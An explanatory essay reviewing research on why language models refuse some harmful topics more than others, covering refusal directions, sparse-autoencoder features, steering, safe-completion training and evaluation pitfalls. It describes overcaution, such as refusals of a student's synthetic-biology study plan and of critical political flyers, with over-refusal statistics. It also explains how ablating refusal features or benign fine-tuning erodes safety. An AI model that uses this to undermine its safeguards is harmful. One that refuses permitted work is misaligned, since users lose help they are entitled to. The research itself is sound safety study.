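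The second result is weaker evidence than the first because "No" is the correct answer here, and a refusal direction also makes words like "No" more likely. The model might therefore have kept saying "No" even if steering had changed its assessment. In an online discussion of the work, the researchers accepted that the refusal direction may mainly make the model produce words associated with refusing, rather than make it decide to withhold an answer.

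The separation appears to be common. *HARC* (2026) reports it in five model families and finds that the two directions diverge most in the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

If recognising harm and refusing are separate steps, a model could refuse fewer requests for legal advice because it does not recognise them as harmful, or because it recognises the harm but does not refuse. Only the first explanation fits the view that topics differ because some seem more harmful. The online summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that the harmfulness direction may vary between harm categories, while the refusal direction is more consistent. This suggests that topic affects whether a model recognises harm more than whether it acts on that recognition.

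### Where topic enters

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, traced how the two steps are connected. They tested Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on harmful questions in 11 categories. For the seven categories in which the models refused more than 80% of requests, they identified the features that most influenced refusal. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in all seven categories. The others appeared in only some categories and seemed to represent particular harms, such as drugs or violence.

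Weakening the common features reduced refusals in every category. It had a larger effect than weakening the category-specific features, even on requests from the category those features came from. The specific features still mattered because they help activate the common ones. When the researchers weakened the specific features, activity in the common features fell by about half in both models. Weakening a random set of features 100 times as large reduced that activity by only 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama.

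Different features detect different harms, and a small shared set of features turns any of these detections into a refusal. However, Yeo and colleagues left out the four categories that the models refused less often. Those categories could show whether a low refusal rate comes from poor detection of the harm or from a poor connection between detection and the shared features.

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) come closer to answering this in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, which covers all 11 categories and three models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B). For each category, they wrote 100 pairs of requests that differed mainly in whether they were harmful. In one pair, the harmful request is for a plan to grow cannabis in secret, and the harmless one is for a plan to grow heirloom tomatoes. They subtracted the average activation for the harmless requests from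 the average for the harmful ones to get a harm direction for each category. They also used a mixed set of pairs from all categories to get a general harm direction.

They then removed the general part from each category's direction:

category remainder = category direction − the part of it that lies along the general direction.

The remainder is at right angles to general harm. If models used only one scale of harm, the remainder should contain only subject matter, and adding it to a harmless request should not make the request seem dangerous.

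Adding the remainder for hate, harassment and violence, or the one for adult content, made all three models much more likely to say that a harmless instruction could cause harm. The remainders for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy had small effects, and those for the other five categories (malware, economic harm, fraud, political campaigning and tailored financial advice) had little or no effect.

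The first four of those five categories are the topics on which Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo lost the most safety after harmless further training, and the fifth, professional advice, is the one models refuse least. Perhaps refusals on these topics depend entirely on the general harm signal, while refusals of hate speech also depend on a signal specific to that topic. Park and colleagues did not test this, and the match is imperfect because child abuse has only a small effect here, although open models tend to be especially safe on it. A weak remainder also doesn't mean that the model represents a category as only slightly harmful, since the general part may be strong.

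The three models gave similar results for which remainders made a request seem harmful, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.97 for each pair of models. The results were less similar for which remainders caused refusals of harmless requests, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.80. The remainder for adult content caused the most refusals in Gemma and Qwen but ranked fifth in Llama.

Within one model, a remainder that makes more instructions seem harmful can also cause fewer refusals. In Qwen, the remainder for hate, harassment and violence increased the share of harmless instructions that the model called potentially harmful by about 61 percentage points but made it refuse only 1% of them. The remainder for illegal activity increased that share by only 5 points but made the model refuse 7%. In general, though, the two effects increased together, with rank correlations between 0.81 and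 0.94 within each model.

Both rankings are based on only 11 categories, and Park and colleagues had to steer Qwen more than twice as strongly as the other models to see much change. They also counted refusals by searching for fixed phrases. Still, a second set of 100 harmless instructions gave consistent results.

Each remainder is at right angles to the general harm direction, but adding it in one layer usually made the activations in later layers more similar to that direction than random additions did. This fits the picture of many detectors and one alarm, because the model seems to convert specific signs of harm into a general one as it processes the request.

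### The version that survives

A single cut-off on a single scale of harm can't fully explain refusals, because models with the same sense of harm would then rank topics in the same order by refusal rate, and they don't. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Llama 3.1 70B refused requests for specialised advice much more often than requests for defamatory text, while GPT-5.3 did the reverse. The samples were small, but a reversal this large is unlikely to be chance. The models might disagree about which topic is more harmful, but Park and colleagues found that their three models agreed closely about harm and less closely about refusing.

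A looser rule fits better:

refuse *x* if *h*(*x*) > *c*(topic).

On the revised view, models use one mechanism to refuse requests across harmful topics, and refusal rates differ between topics partly because some requests seem more harmful than others. But the level of harm that triggers a refusal also depends on the topic and the model. This version is compatible with the coverage view. A model may need only a few hundred examples to strengthen its general habit of refusing, and then need more examples on a particular topic to recognise the harm in it or to connect that recognition to a refusal. Political campaigning and professional advice would probably need the most examples.

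The evidence for even this version comes mainly from small open models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters. It also mostly leaves out the harmful requests that models answer, which matter most for comparing topics. Yeo and colleagues studied only categories with high refusal rates, and Park and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful request. A direct test would take the topics that a model refuses least and measure whether it internally represents the requests it answers as harmful. If it doesn't, the model has failed to recognise the harm. If it does, the threshold for refusing is high on that topic, which the developer may have intended.

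## The view that developers intend the differences

A developer has good reasons to set different thresholds for different topics. Suppose a model can't tell whether the person asking means harm. Let *p* be the chance that they do, *b* the benefit of answering someone with a legitimate purpose, and *d* the damage from answering someone with a harmful one. Refusing is better when the expected damage is greater than the expected benefit:

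*p* × *d* > (1 − *p*) × *b*, which is the same as *p* > *b* ÷ (*b* + *d*).

If the damage and the benefit are equal, the model should refuse when harm is more likely than not. If the damage is 99 times the benefit, it should refuse when the chance of harm is above 1%. A question about a landlord's duties is much closer to the first case, and a question about making a virus more contagious is well beyond the second. A developer who aimed for the same refusal rate on both would have to refuse to answer tenants' questions or help people build weapons.

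Legality also affects which requests developers want a model to refuse. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. Selling tobacco is legal, and OpenAI wants the model to write the plan without first asking the user to justify it. OpenAI reserves its hard rules, which neither users nor businesses can override, mostly for catastrophic risks, direct physical harm and lawbreaking. Most other rules are defaults that people can change.

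The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, gives its rules different levels of authority, which the blogger thezvi lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The restrictions on content include rules to protect privacy and not to facilitate crime. The rule against giving regulated advice, such as legal or medical advice, is only a default that businesses building on the model can change. So OpenAI intended at least some of the gap between advice and other topics.

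### What OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit

OpenAI and Anthropic both revised their rules for customers in late 2026. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on November 20. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on November 12, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a ConductAtlas page that tracks changes to the document.

| Topic | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Bans developing, obtaining or using weapons, including conventional ones | Bans designing, making, modifying or testing weapons, writing software to aim or fire them, arming drones, and illegal trade |
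| Privacy | Bans monitoring or profiling people, or gathering or sharing their private information, without authorisation | Has similar bans, plus one on tracking people without consent; makes exceptions for purposes such as journalism |
| Gambling | Bans real-money gambling | Has no specific rule, but bans illegal activity in general |
| Legal and medical advice | Bans building or offering tools that give others tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is suitably involved | Allows tailored advice if a qualified person reviews it and the recipient knows that AI produced it; exempts general information |
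| National security | Requires OpenAI's review and approval | Bans uses such as battlefield management, but may adjust its limits in government contracts |

The companies agree most closely on weapons and privacy. They disagree most clearly on gambling. A licensed betting company would need an exception to run its service on OpenAI's models, but apparently not on Anthropic's. If a test found that Claude helped with betting more readily than GPT did, the difference could simply reflect the companies' policies.

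The rule on advice has also become narrower. According to the law firm Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, the October 2025 version banned the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without a professional's involvement. The current ban covers people who build or offer tools for others, so someone who asks ChatGPT about their own lease doesn't violate it. AIR-Bench drew its categories from older policies and counts answering such a question as a failure.

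Even the older rule didn't mean that the model should refuse. Baker Donelson told its clients that ChatGPT would keep answering legal and medical questions. OpenAI distinguishes its usage policies, which cover what customers may do, from the Model Spec, which covers what the model should do. A ban on real-money gambling forbids a customer from running a casino, but doesn't determine whether the model should explain how odds work. Companies can also enforce their rules outside the model, by monitoring use and closing accounts. Conversely, Anthropic warns that a blocked answer doesn't by itself mean that the user broke a rule.

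A low refusal rate on a topic that a usage policy mentions is weak evidence that safety training failed. The rules that developers use in training are more informative.

### From written policy to training

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with safe-completion training, which Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. The method links policy to training unusually directly. Every safety-related prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit behaviour, and each category has its own written specification of which answers are safe.

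In the first of two training stages, the researchers give a reasoning model a prompt and the specification for the prompt's category, then record its reasoning and answer. A judge model discards unsafe answers. The researchers then train the new model on the remaining examples without the specification in the prompt, so the model has to learn the rules. It learns to choose between a full answer, a safe completion (general guidance without dangerous detail) and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives.

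The second stage is reinforcement learning, with two scores between 0 and 1 for each answer:

reward = helpfulness × safety.

Suppose a user asks how thieves steal cars. To use invented scores, working instructions might get 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A flat refusal might get 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A broad overview of well-known methods, which OpenAI permits, might get 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. Minor violations get intermediate safety scores, so the penalty grows with severity. OpenAI's earlier training instead rewarded the model according to whether it correctly refused.

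OpenAI rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour at the same time. Refusal used to depend on whether the user seemed to want advice or instructions for wrongdoing, and now depends on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. As an exception, the model should refuse to give even general information to a user who states a harmful intent, such as a plan to blow up a building.

Under this system, refusal rates should differ between topics. The model gets a higher reward for a general answer than for a refusal if the general answer is safe, but it gets the highest reward for a good refusal if even an outline is dangerous. A study that counts refusals would find large gaps between such topics that OpenAI intended.

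Yuan and colleagues compared the method with refusal training using two pairs of models. For the controlled comparison, they trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. The other pair, the released models o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, differ in many other respects too. All four models answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, four times each, and automated graders graded the answers against the policy for each category.

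In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made the model safer on ambiguous requests and left its safety about the same on harmless and malicious ones. Its safe answers to malicious requests became much more helpful, gaining more than one point on a four-point scale. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones. The results also varied by category:

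| Category | Share of prompts | Controlled comparison | GPT-5 Thinking compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 67% | Safer on ambiguous requests, slightly less safe on malicious ones | Safer, especially on ambiguous and malicious requests |
| Hate | 14% | Safer, mainly on malicious requests | Safer, especially on malicious requests |
| Sensitive information | 10% | As safe or safer | Safer |
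| Erotic content | 9% | As safe or safer | Safer, especially on malicious requests |

OpenAI is unlikely to have wanted the small loss of safety on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues play it down because models trained this way tended to make less serious mistakes. On a separate set of 620 prompts about biological risks, for instance, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Even so, the same training method raised safety in one category and slightly lowered it in part of another, so a deliberate policy can have uneven effects that nobody planned.

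The automated graders applied OpenAI's own policy, which could favour a model trained on it. Human reviewers who had not seen the policy gave similar verdicts on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the other model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of pairs and the other model's more helpful in 30%. A bigger limitation is that "illicit behaviour" ranges from shoplifting to biological weapons, so these results can't show whether the model treats fraud and weapons as differently as OpenAI intended.

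### A separate setting for each kind of refusal

A developer who wants to change the refusal rate for one kind of request usually has to change the training data and retrain the model. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) found a way to avoid retraining for each change. They trained Llama 3 8B to begin each answer with a marker for either a normal reply or one of five kinds of refusal.

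Before it writes anything, the model assigns a probability to each marker. The developer chooses a threshold *T* between 0 and 1. The system inserts a refusal marker if it is the most probable of the five and

P(marker) > *T*.

The model then usually refuses. Lowering the threshold produces more refusals, and the developer can lower it for only some kinds of refusal. This deliberately applies the rule *h*(*x*) > *c*(topic), which seems to fit the evidence from inside ordinary models.

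Jain and colleagues' training data included about 10,000 refusals and 1,000 harmless requests that resembled ones the model should refuse. They tested the model on 1,379 requests, 379 of which it should have answered, and could change the refusal rate for one kind of request by adjusting the marker for that kind.

But harmful requests were only one of the five kinds in the experiment, which also included incomplete requests and ones that treat the model as a person. The experiment shows that a developer can control refusals of harmful requests separately from refusals of vague ones. Controlling refusals about privacy separately from refusals about violence may be harder, because the refusal directions for different harmful topics are much more alike.

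### Differences between developers and countries

If developers choose what their models refuse, models from different companies should disagree most where the companies' values or legal obligations differ. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) found this pattern when they compared Llama 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and two models built by training Llama 3.3 70B further (DeepSeek-R1-70B and Perplexity's R1-1776-70B).

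All four models refused requests about topics such as human trafficking, weapons and self-harm, but they differed sharply on politics. The DeepSeek model refused to discuss subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, including Taiwan, human rights and censorship, while Llama and Claude discussed them. Since the DeepSeek model started out as Llama, these refusals must come from DeepSeek's additional training rather than Meta's pretraining text.

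The differences look intentional, and they may well be, but Rager and colleagues caution that a model can also learn to refuse a topic by accident, by generalising from training data about something else. They say outsiders would need the training data to tell whether a refusal was intended.

The caution is justified, because one version of the Perplexity model did the opposite of what its developer publicly intended. Perplexity had trained the model specifically to remove DeepSeek's political censorship, and the full version discussed the sensitive subjects. A compressed version, which stored the model's weights less precisely to save computing power, refused ten groups of political topics that the full version answered. One of Perplexity's engineers confirmed that the company was serving the compressed version to customers. Perplexity had fixed the problem by April 2025.

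A model's response can also depend on which country the request concerns. In March 2026 the Oversight Board asked ten models from six companies about leaders and governments in ten places. Five (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The Board sent every request in English from Australia and switched off the cloud providers' optional filters. It collected 13,524 answers, and its automated labels agreed with human ones on 97% of a sample.

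| Request | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Write a critical protest flyer or satirical poem | 14% | 34% |
| Give a yes-or-no opinion on a leader or government | 41% | 41% |
| Justify violence, or write a satirical poem about it | 94% | 92% |

Refusals to give opinions look like developers' choices. They don't depend on the country, but they differ greatly between models. Grok 4 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick almost never refused to give an opinion, while Claude Opus 4 often did. These differences fit the companies' stated aims, since xAI says it wants to maximise users' control and Anthropic says it trains Claude to be politically even-handed.

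The refusals of flyers and poems are harder to explain as policy. Llama 4 Maverick refused none of these requests for the permissive places and 30% for the restrictive ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% and 59% respectively. It refused all five requests for a flyer criticising Xi Jinping. Its explanations included a general ban on flyers about political leaders, but such a ban can't explain these results, because the model wrote all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles. The Board warns that a model's explanation of its own behaviour is unreliable.

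Local law does not fully explain the differences either. Taiwan is one of the permissive places, but requests about it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests for critical material about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other four permissive places. The models may have learned to treat some political subjects as dangerous regardless of local law.

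The published policies don't call for such a pattern either. Anthropic bans deceptive political content but not honest criticism of governments, and it forbids customers to use Claude to find material for a government to censor. OpenAI bans political campaigning, which might cover some protest flyers, but the ban applies equally in every country. The Board concludes that the cause is unclear and could be biased training data, a side effect of several kinds of training, deliberate restriction or some mixture of these.

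### Refusals that policy does not explain

Developers' intentions best explain the refusal rate for specialised advice, which is the lowest of any topic. Both companies allow their models to give general legal and medical information. The benefits are large, and a careful answer usually does little harm. GPT-5.3 answers half of the requests for specialised advice in a safety test, and this may be roughly what OpenAI intends.

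Developers' intentions are a much worse explanation for weak refusals on topics that a developer treats as off limits. Claude Opus 4.6 declined only half of the requests about indiscriminate weapons in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, although weapons are among the subjects that Anthropic's current rules cover in most detail. Anthropic might deliberately rely on its filters to block some of these requests, but no filter stopped the ones that Claude answered. This evidence is uncertain mainly because some of those requests may have been mild enough to deserve an answer.

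Privacy is a similar but smaller case. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* gives privacy violations and bomb-making as its two examples of things for which a model should never provide detailed instructions. GPT-5.3 nevertheless answered two of the ten privacy requests in the same test, while refusing every self-harm request. Two answers are weak evidence, but OpenAI's policy gives no obvious reason for the model to refuse privacy requests less often than self-harm requests.

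OpenAI itself doesn't claim that its models behave as intended. It gives four reasons why they fall short of the Model Spec:

- Training can lag behind changes to the document, which OpenAI writes to be up to three months ahead of its models.
- Training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the document.
- No training process can cover every situation.
- A model can learn the right answers for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

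The third reason resembles the coverage view, and the fourth concerns how models generalise. So even a company with a detailed policy expects the other explanations to account for some of its models' behaviour.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, measured how far OpenAI's models depart from the Model Spec. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two values, such as being helpful and preventing harm. They used three models from different companies to judge whether the answers of five OpenAI models complied with the spec.

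In a random sample of 1,000 requests, at least one of the five models gave an answer that the judges considered a violation or unclear on 24% of them. The figure was 82% for requests on which OpenAI's models disagreed strongly with each other, and all five failed on 5% of those. The requests were difficult by design, so the rates would be far lower in everyday use. The results still show that OpenAI's models can treat the same request quite differently, even though they are all subject to the same published rules.

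Some of the failures come from the rules themselves. Zhang and colleagues found that the instruction to assume good intentions can conflict with the safety rules, so that a model breaks a rule whether it answers or refuses. On other requests, the rules are too loose to determine what the model should do. For example, all five models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The judges considered all the answers compliant.

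Agreement between models doesn't prove that developers intended it either. All five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues think the refusals conflict with the Model Spec, which tells models to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. OpenAI could reply that its rules on factual accuracy justify refusing. The three judges often disagreed in this way. Each pair agreed on 68% to 77% of answers, and overall agreement was only moderate (kappa 0.42).

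Refusals by topic also differed between developers. OpenAI's models gave flat refusals unusually often on chemical risks, and Claude Opus 4 did so on biological risks. The researchers attribute the Claude result to a classifier that Anthropic runs alongside the model, which focuses particularly on biological risks. So Anthropic chose to be stricter about biology, but it presumably didn't choose to block a student's request for a study plan in synthetic biology, a refusal that Zhang and colleagues found. A developer can intend a high refusal rate on a topic without intending many of the individual refusals.

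### What developers would have to publish

An outsider who finds a low refusal rate needs to know what rate the developer was aiming for. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promises users transparency about the important rules behind its models' behaviour, and it has argued that a public target helps people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature". The published document does this for broad rules, but OpenAI notes that it leaves out some internal policy distinctions. The specifications that shaped GPT-5's answers in each category are internal policy too.

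Developers could help most by publishing those specifications, with examples of requests that the model should answer fully, answer in part or refuse. Each specification would need a date, because training can't reflect rules written after it. Developers would also need to report results by topic for both harmful and harmless requests, before and after safety training, and with and without outside filters.

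Suppose a developer's rules call for refusing nearly all harmful requests about fraud but only a third of a particular set of advice questions. If a model refused 60% of the fraud requests and 33% of the advice questions, it would be failing on fraud, even though its refusal rate there is higher. A reader who didn't know the rules would probably conclude that it was failing on advice instead.

These figures would show whether a gap was intended, but not what caused an unintended one. To find the cause, researchers would need the safety training data, or at least a count of examples by topic. The developers of Tulu 3, an open model, published its safety data, so Rager and colleagues could check the refusals they found against the 36 topics in it. They couldn't do this for Claude, Llama or DeepSeek.

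On political topics, the Oversight Board also wants companies to report government requests that affect a model's answers, including requests made during training. It wants them to tell users when a law, a company rule or government pressure caused a refusal. An Australian whose request for a flyer about the King of Thailand is refused would then know whether the company had decided to apply Thai law abroad.

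## The view that much of the difference comes from measurement

A test can show a gap between two topics even when the model treats them alike. The requests on one topic may be milder, or too few to give a reliable rate. The judge may make more mistakes on one topic than the other, and a model that produces nonsense may be counted as safe.

### Requests of unequal severity

Suppose a model refuses 95% of severe requests and 60% of mild ones, whatever the topic. If 90% of a test's requests about violence are severe, the model refuses 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5% of them. If 20% of the test's requests for advice are severe, the model refuses 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 60 = 67% of those. The gap of nearly 25 points comes entirely from the different mix of severe and mild requests in each category.

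Something like this may explain part of AIR-Bench's low refusal rate for regulated advice. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) took 50 AIR-Bench requests about regulated advice and automated decisions, and 39 about more obvious harms such as violence and crime. They added variations that changed details such as names and places, then had six language models classify each request as safe, unsafe or dual-use. The table gives the percentage that each model classified as safe.

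| Judge | Advice and automated decisions | Violence and other obvious harms |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81 | 7 |
| Command A | 75 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73 | 2 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 68 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45 | 7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13 | 0 |

Four of the six judges saw nothing wrong with most of the requests in the first group. If they are right, AIR-Bench counts sensible answers to those requests as failures.

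But the judges are also chat models with safety training. If that training rarely covers bad financial advice, they may fail to detect the harm for the same reason that other models fail to refuse. Vishnubhotla and colleagues lean towards this explanation and suggest that safety fine-tuning should cover more than explicit harms. Only human ratings of severity could settle the question.

The Llama Guard screening in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* ruled out 87 of SORRY-Bench's 440 requests as too mild, but the rest could still differ a lot in severity. For example, a request for a tutorial on paralysing someone with a knife and one for unlicensed legal advice can both pass the cut-off.

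### Ten requests per topic

Suppose a test has 45 topics with ten requests on each, and a model's true refusal rate is 80% on every topic. The chance that the model refuses all ten requests on a given topic is 0.8¹⁰, or about 10.7%, so it would refuse every request on about five of the 45 topics. The chance that it refuses five or fewer is about 3.3%, so it would refuse half or fewer of the requests on one or two topics. Someone who saw only these results would probably conclude that safety training had worked perfectly on some topics and failed on others.

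SORRY-Bench, with ten requests on each of 44 topics, is almost exactly this size.

Testing more models does not solve the problem. If a topic has *n* requests and *m* models answer each one, the variance of the topic's average rate is roughly

(variance between requests ÷ *n*) + (remaining variance ÷ (*n* × *m*)).

Testing more models shrinks only the second term. In the extreme case, every model refuses exactly the same requests. With ten requests and a true rate of 80%, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is then about 13 percentage points, whether the researchers test one model or 16. If the 160 responses from 16 models were all independent, it would be about 3 points.

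Real models fall somewhere in between, but this still undermines much of the ranking in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*. Ten of its 14 topics have average rates between 70% and 86%. Even if the standard error were only 6 points, ten topics with identical true rates would typically span 19 points, more than the observed spread.

They repeated their analysis with 13 of the models and a set of 262 requests, 124 of them new. The style of refusals hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98. But this check covered how the models refused, such as whether they apologised, so it doesn't show whether the topics would keep their order.

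Chance also affects training. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of ordinary instructions that earlier researchers had used to study the loss of safety. They trained each model on each dataset five times, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices made during training, and then tested the resulting models on SORRY-Bench.

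After four passes through the Dolly dataset, one copy of the Llama model complied with 73% of the harmful requests and another with 82%. The gap is about 40 of the 440 requests, and nothing in the data or settings explains it. Part of the gap came from randomness in how the models generate answers. One model criticized the user for requesting an insult about Asian students, then produced hostile remarks about them when given the same request again.

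Fraser and colleagues did not break these swings down by topic, but a rate based on ten requests should swing more than one based on 440. This is a problem for any study that trains a model once and then ranks topics by how much safety the model lost on each. The overall loss of safety is a more reliable finding, since compliance rose substantially in every open model they trained.

OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini was an exception, as its compliance with harmful requests fell after the same kind of training. The researchers suspect that OpenAI adds safeguards to its fine-tuning service. During the tests, OpenAI flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of SORRY-Bench's ten requests to promote political beliefs. The researchers therefore dropped those requests from the remaining runs, which removed the whole topic from the results.

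### Judges that err more on some topics

Two numbers describe how well a judge detects refusals. The true-positive rate is the share of real refusals that it labels as refusals. The false-positive rate is the share of other answers that it wrongly labels as refusals. The rate that researchers observe is

observed rate = false-positive rate + (true-positive rate − false-positive rate) × true rate.

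Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use this relation to test whether a model's failure rate is below a safety limit. Rearranging it gives a correction for an imperfect judge:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (true-positive rate − false-positive rate).

The correction works only if the two error rates are accurate for the topic. In the invented example below, the model refuses 80% of requests on both topics, but the judge misses more refusals of requests for advice, perhaps because those refusals are gentler.

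| | Violence | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| True refusal rate | 80% | 80% |
| Judge's true-positive rate | 95% | 75% |
| Judge's false-positive rate | 5% | 5% |
| Observed refusal rate | 77% | 61% |
| After one correction for both topics | 90% | 70% |
| After a separate correction for each topic | 80% | 80% |

The single correction uses the average true-positive rate of 85%. It gives (77 − 5) ÷ (85 − 5) = 90% for violence and (61 − 5) ÷ (85 − 5) = 70% for advice. The judge's uneven errors produced a 16-point gap where none existed, and the correction widens it to 20 points.

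Judges seem less reliable on advice. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had their six judges assess GPT-4o Mini's answers as well as the requests. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When the judges assessed whether an answer was safe, alpha was 0.60 for violence and other obvious harms but −0.04 for advice and automated decisions.

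The judges gave matching labels 74% of the time on advice and automated decisions, because most of them labeled nearly everything safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead labeled most of these answers unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. No correction formula can fix this disagreement, because Claude Haiku 4.5 was applying a different standard.

It is much easier to judge whether an answer is a refusal than whether it is safe. The judges agreed on refusals more than 99% of the time for advice and 95% of the time for obvious harms. GPT-4o Mini refused almost none of the requests for advice, so the first figure partly reflects how easy the task was. Still, topic comparisons based on refusals should be more trustworthy than those based on safety.

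A separate correction for each topic takes many human labels. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, people labelled 100 answers, 77 as non-compliant and 23 as compliant. That averages fewer than two compliant answers for each of the 14 topics, far too few to estimate a false-positive rate per topic.

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) offer a partial remedy. Because a judge's reliability is "rarely uniform", they estimate its error rates separately for different groups of answers. They use the human labels to set a plausible range for each error rate, which keeps small samples from producing wild estimates. This reduced the average squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. They grouped answers by the judge's confidence, but researchers could also group them by topic.

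A judge model sometimes returns no label. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* tried Claude Opus 4.8 as a second judge, but Anthropic's filters blocked five of the 100 sample answers. Three concerned malware, one weapons and one violent crime, so the missing labels came from the most dangerous topics, where a mistake matters most.

### Nonsense and other answers that aren't refusals

Gibberish in reply to a request for a bomb recipe is harmless, but if a judge counts it as safe, a broken model will look like a well-trained one. Researchers found in June 2026 that a judge can also make the opposite mistake.

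In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four small Llama and Qwen models on five harmless datasets. Two of the datasets taught the models to answer with a single letter or a yes or no. Some of the Qwen models then answered harmful requests the same way, and Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe.

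For Qwen3 8B, the measured rate of harmful answers rose from 7% to 36% after training on multiple-choice science questions. The model had mostly lost the ability to answer in sentences, but the rate alone would suggest that training had destroyed its safety. The researchers recommend also reporting perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model, because it tends to be high for nonsense. They don't report which topics produced the most nonsense, so its effect on the differences between topics is unknown.

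They also argue that researchers should first choose training settings that make a model good at its new task, as a company would, and only then measure safety. This choice affects the result because, on average, safety fell in the first one or two passes through the data but often recovered later. Both 8-billion-parameter models usually ended about as safe as they began. Fraser and colleagues found no such recovery, but they counted compliance, which isn't always harmful, while this study mainly counted harmful answers.

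The choice of test could reverse the conclusion. After training on maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B gave fewer harmful answers than before on SORRY-Bench but more on another set of harmful requests.

Fraser and colleagues' examples show why measures of compliance and harm can differ so much. When asked for insults to use on a relative at Easter dinner, one model made a mild remark about the economy and another produced a list of crude abuse. SORRY-Bench's judge counted both as compliance. On an automatic toxicity scale from 0 to 1, the first answer scored 0.04 and the second 0.90.

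A refusal rate can also mislead if its denominator leaves out some answers. Yang and colleagues report that refusals made up 78% of Qwen3.5's safe answers on sexual and vulgar content and 70% on illegal activities, figures that exclude all unsafe answers. Suppose a model answers 100 requests on each of two topics. On the first, 60 answers are safe, including 42 refusals. On the second, 90 are safe, including 54 refusals. Refusals make up a larger share of the safe answers on the first topic (70% against 60%), although the model refused more requests on the second.

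### An audit of 21 open models

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, published in May 2026, measured over-refusal and harmful compliance together in 21 open-weight models. The researchers collected more than 7 million answers on four tests: OR-Bench, XSTest, ToxiGen (hateful and harmless statements about demographic groups) and BOLD (mostly harmless prompts about people and groups, drawn from Wikipedia). They calculated the over-refusal rate from only the harmless requests and the harmful compliance rate from only the toxic ones.

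The table gives some of the results in percent.

| Model | Harmful compliance, OR-Bench | Over-refusal, OR-Bench | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3 | 11.1 | 4.2 | 17.1 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 0.0 | 9.5 | 8.9 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 29.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Airavata 7B | 11.7 | 40.7 | 1.6 | 50.0 |

Across the 21 models, the correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance was −0.032, practically zero. The researchers conclude that how often a model refuses harmless requests is essentially useless for predicting how it handles harmful ones.

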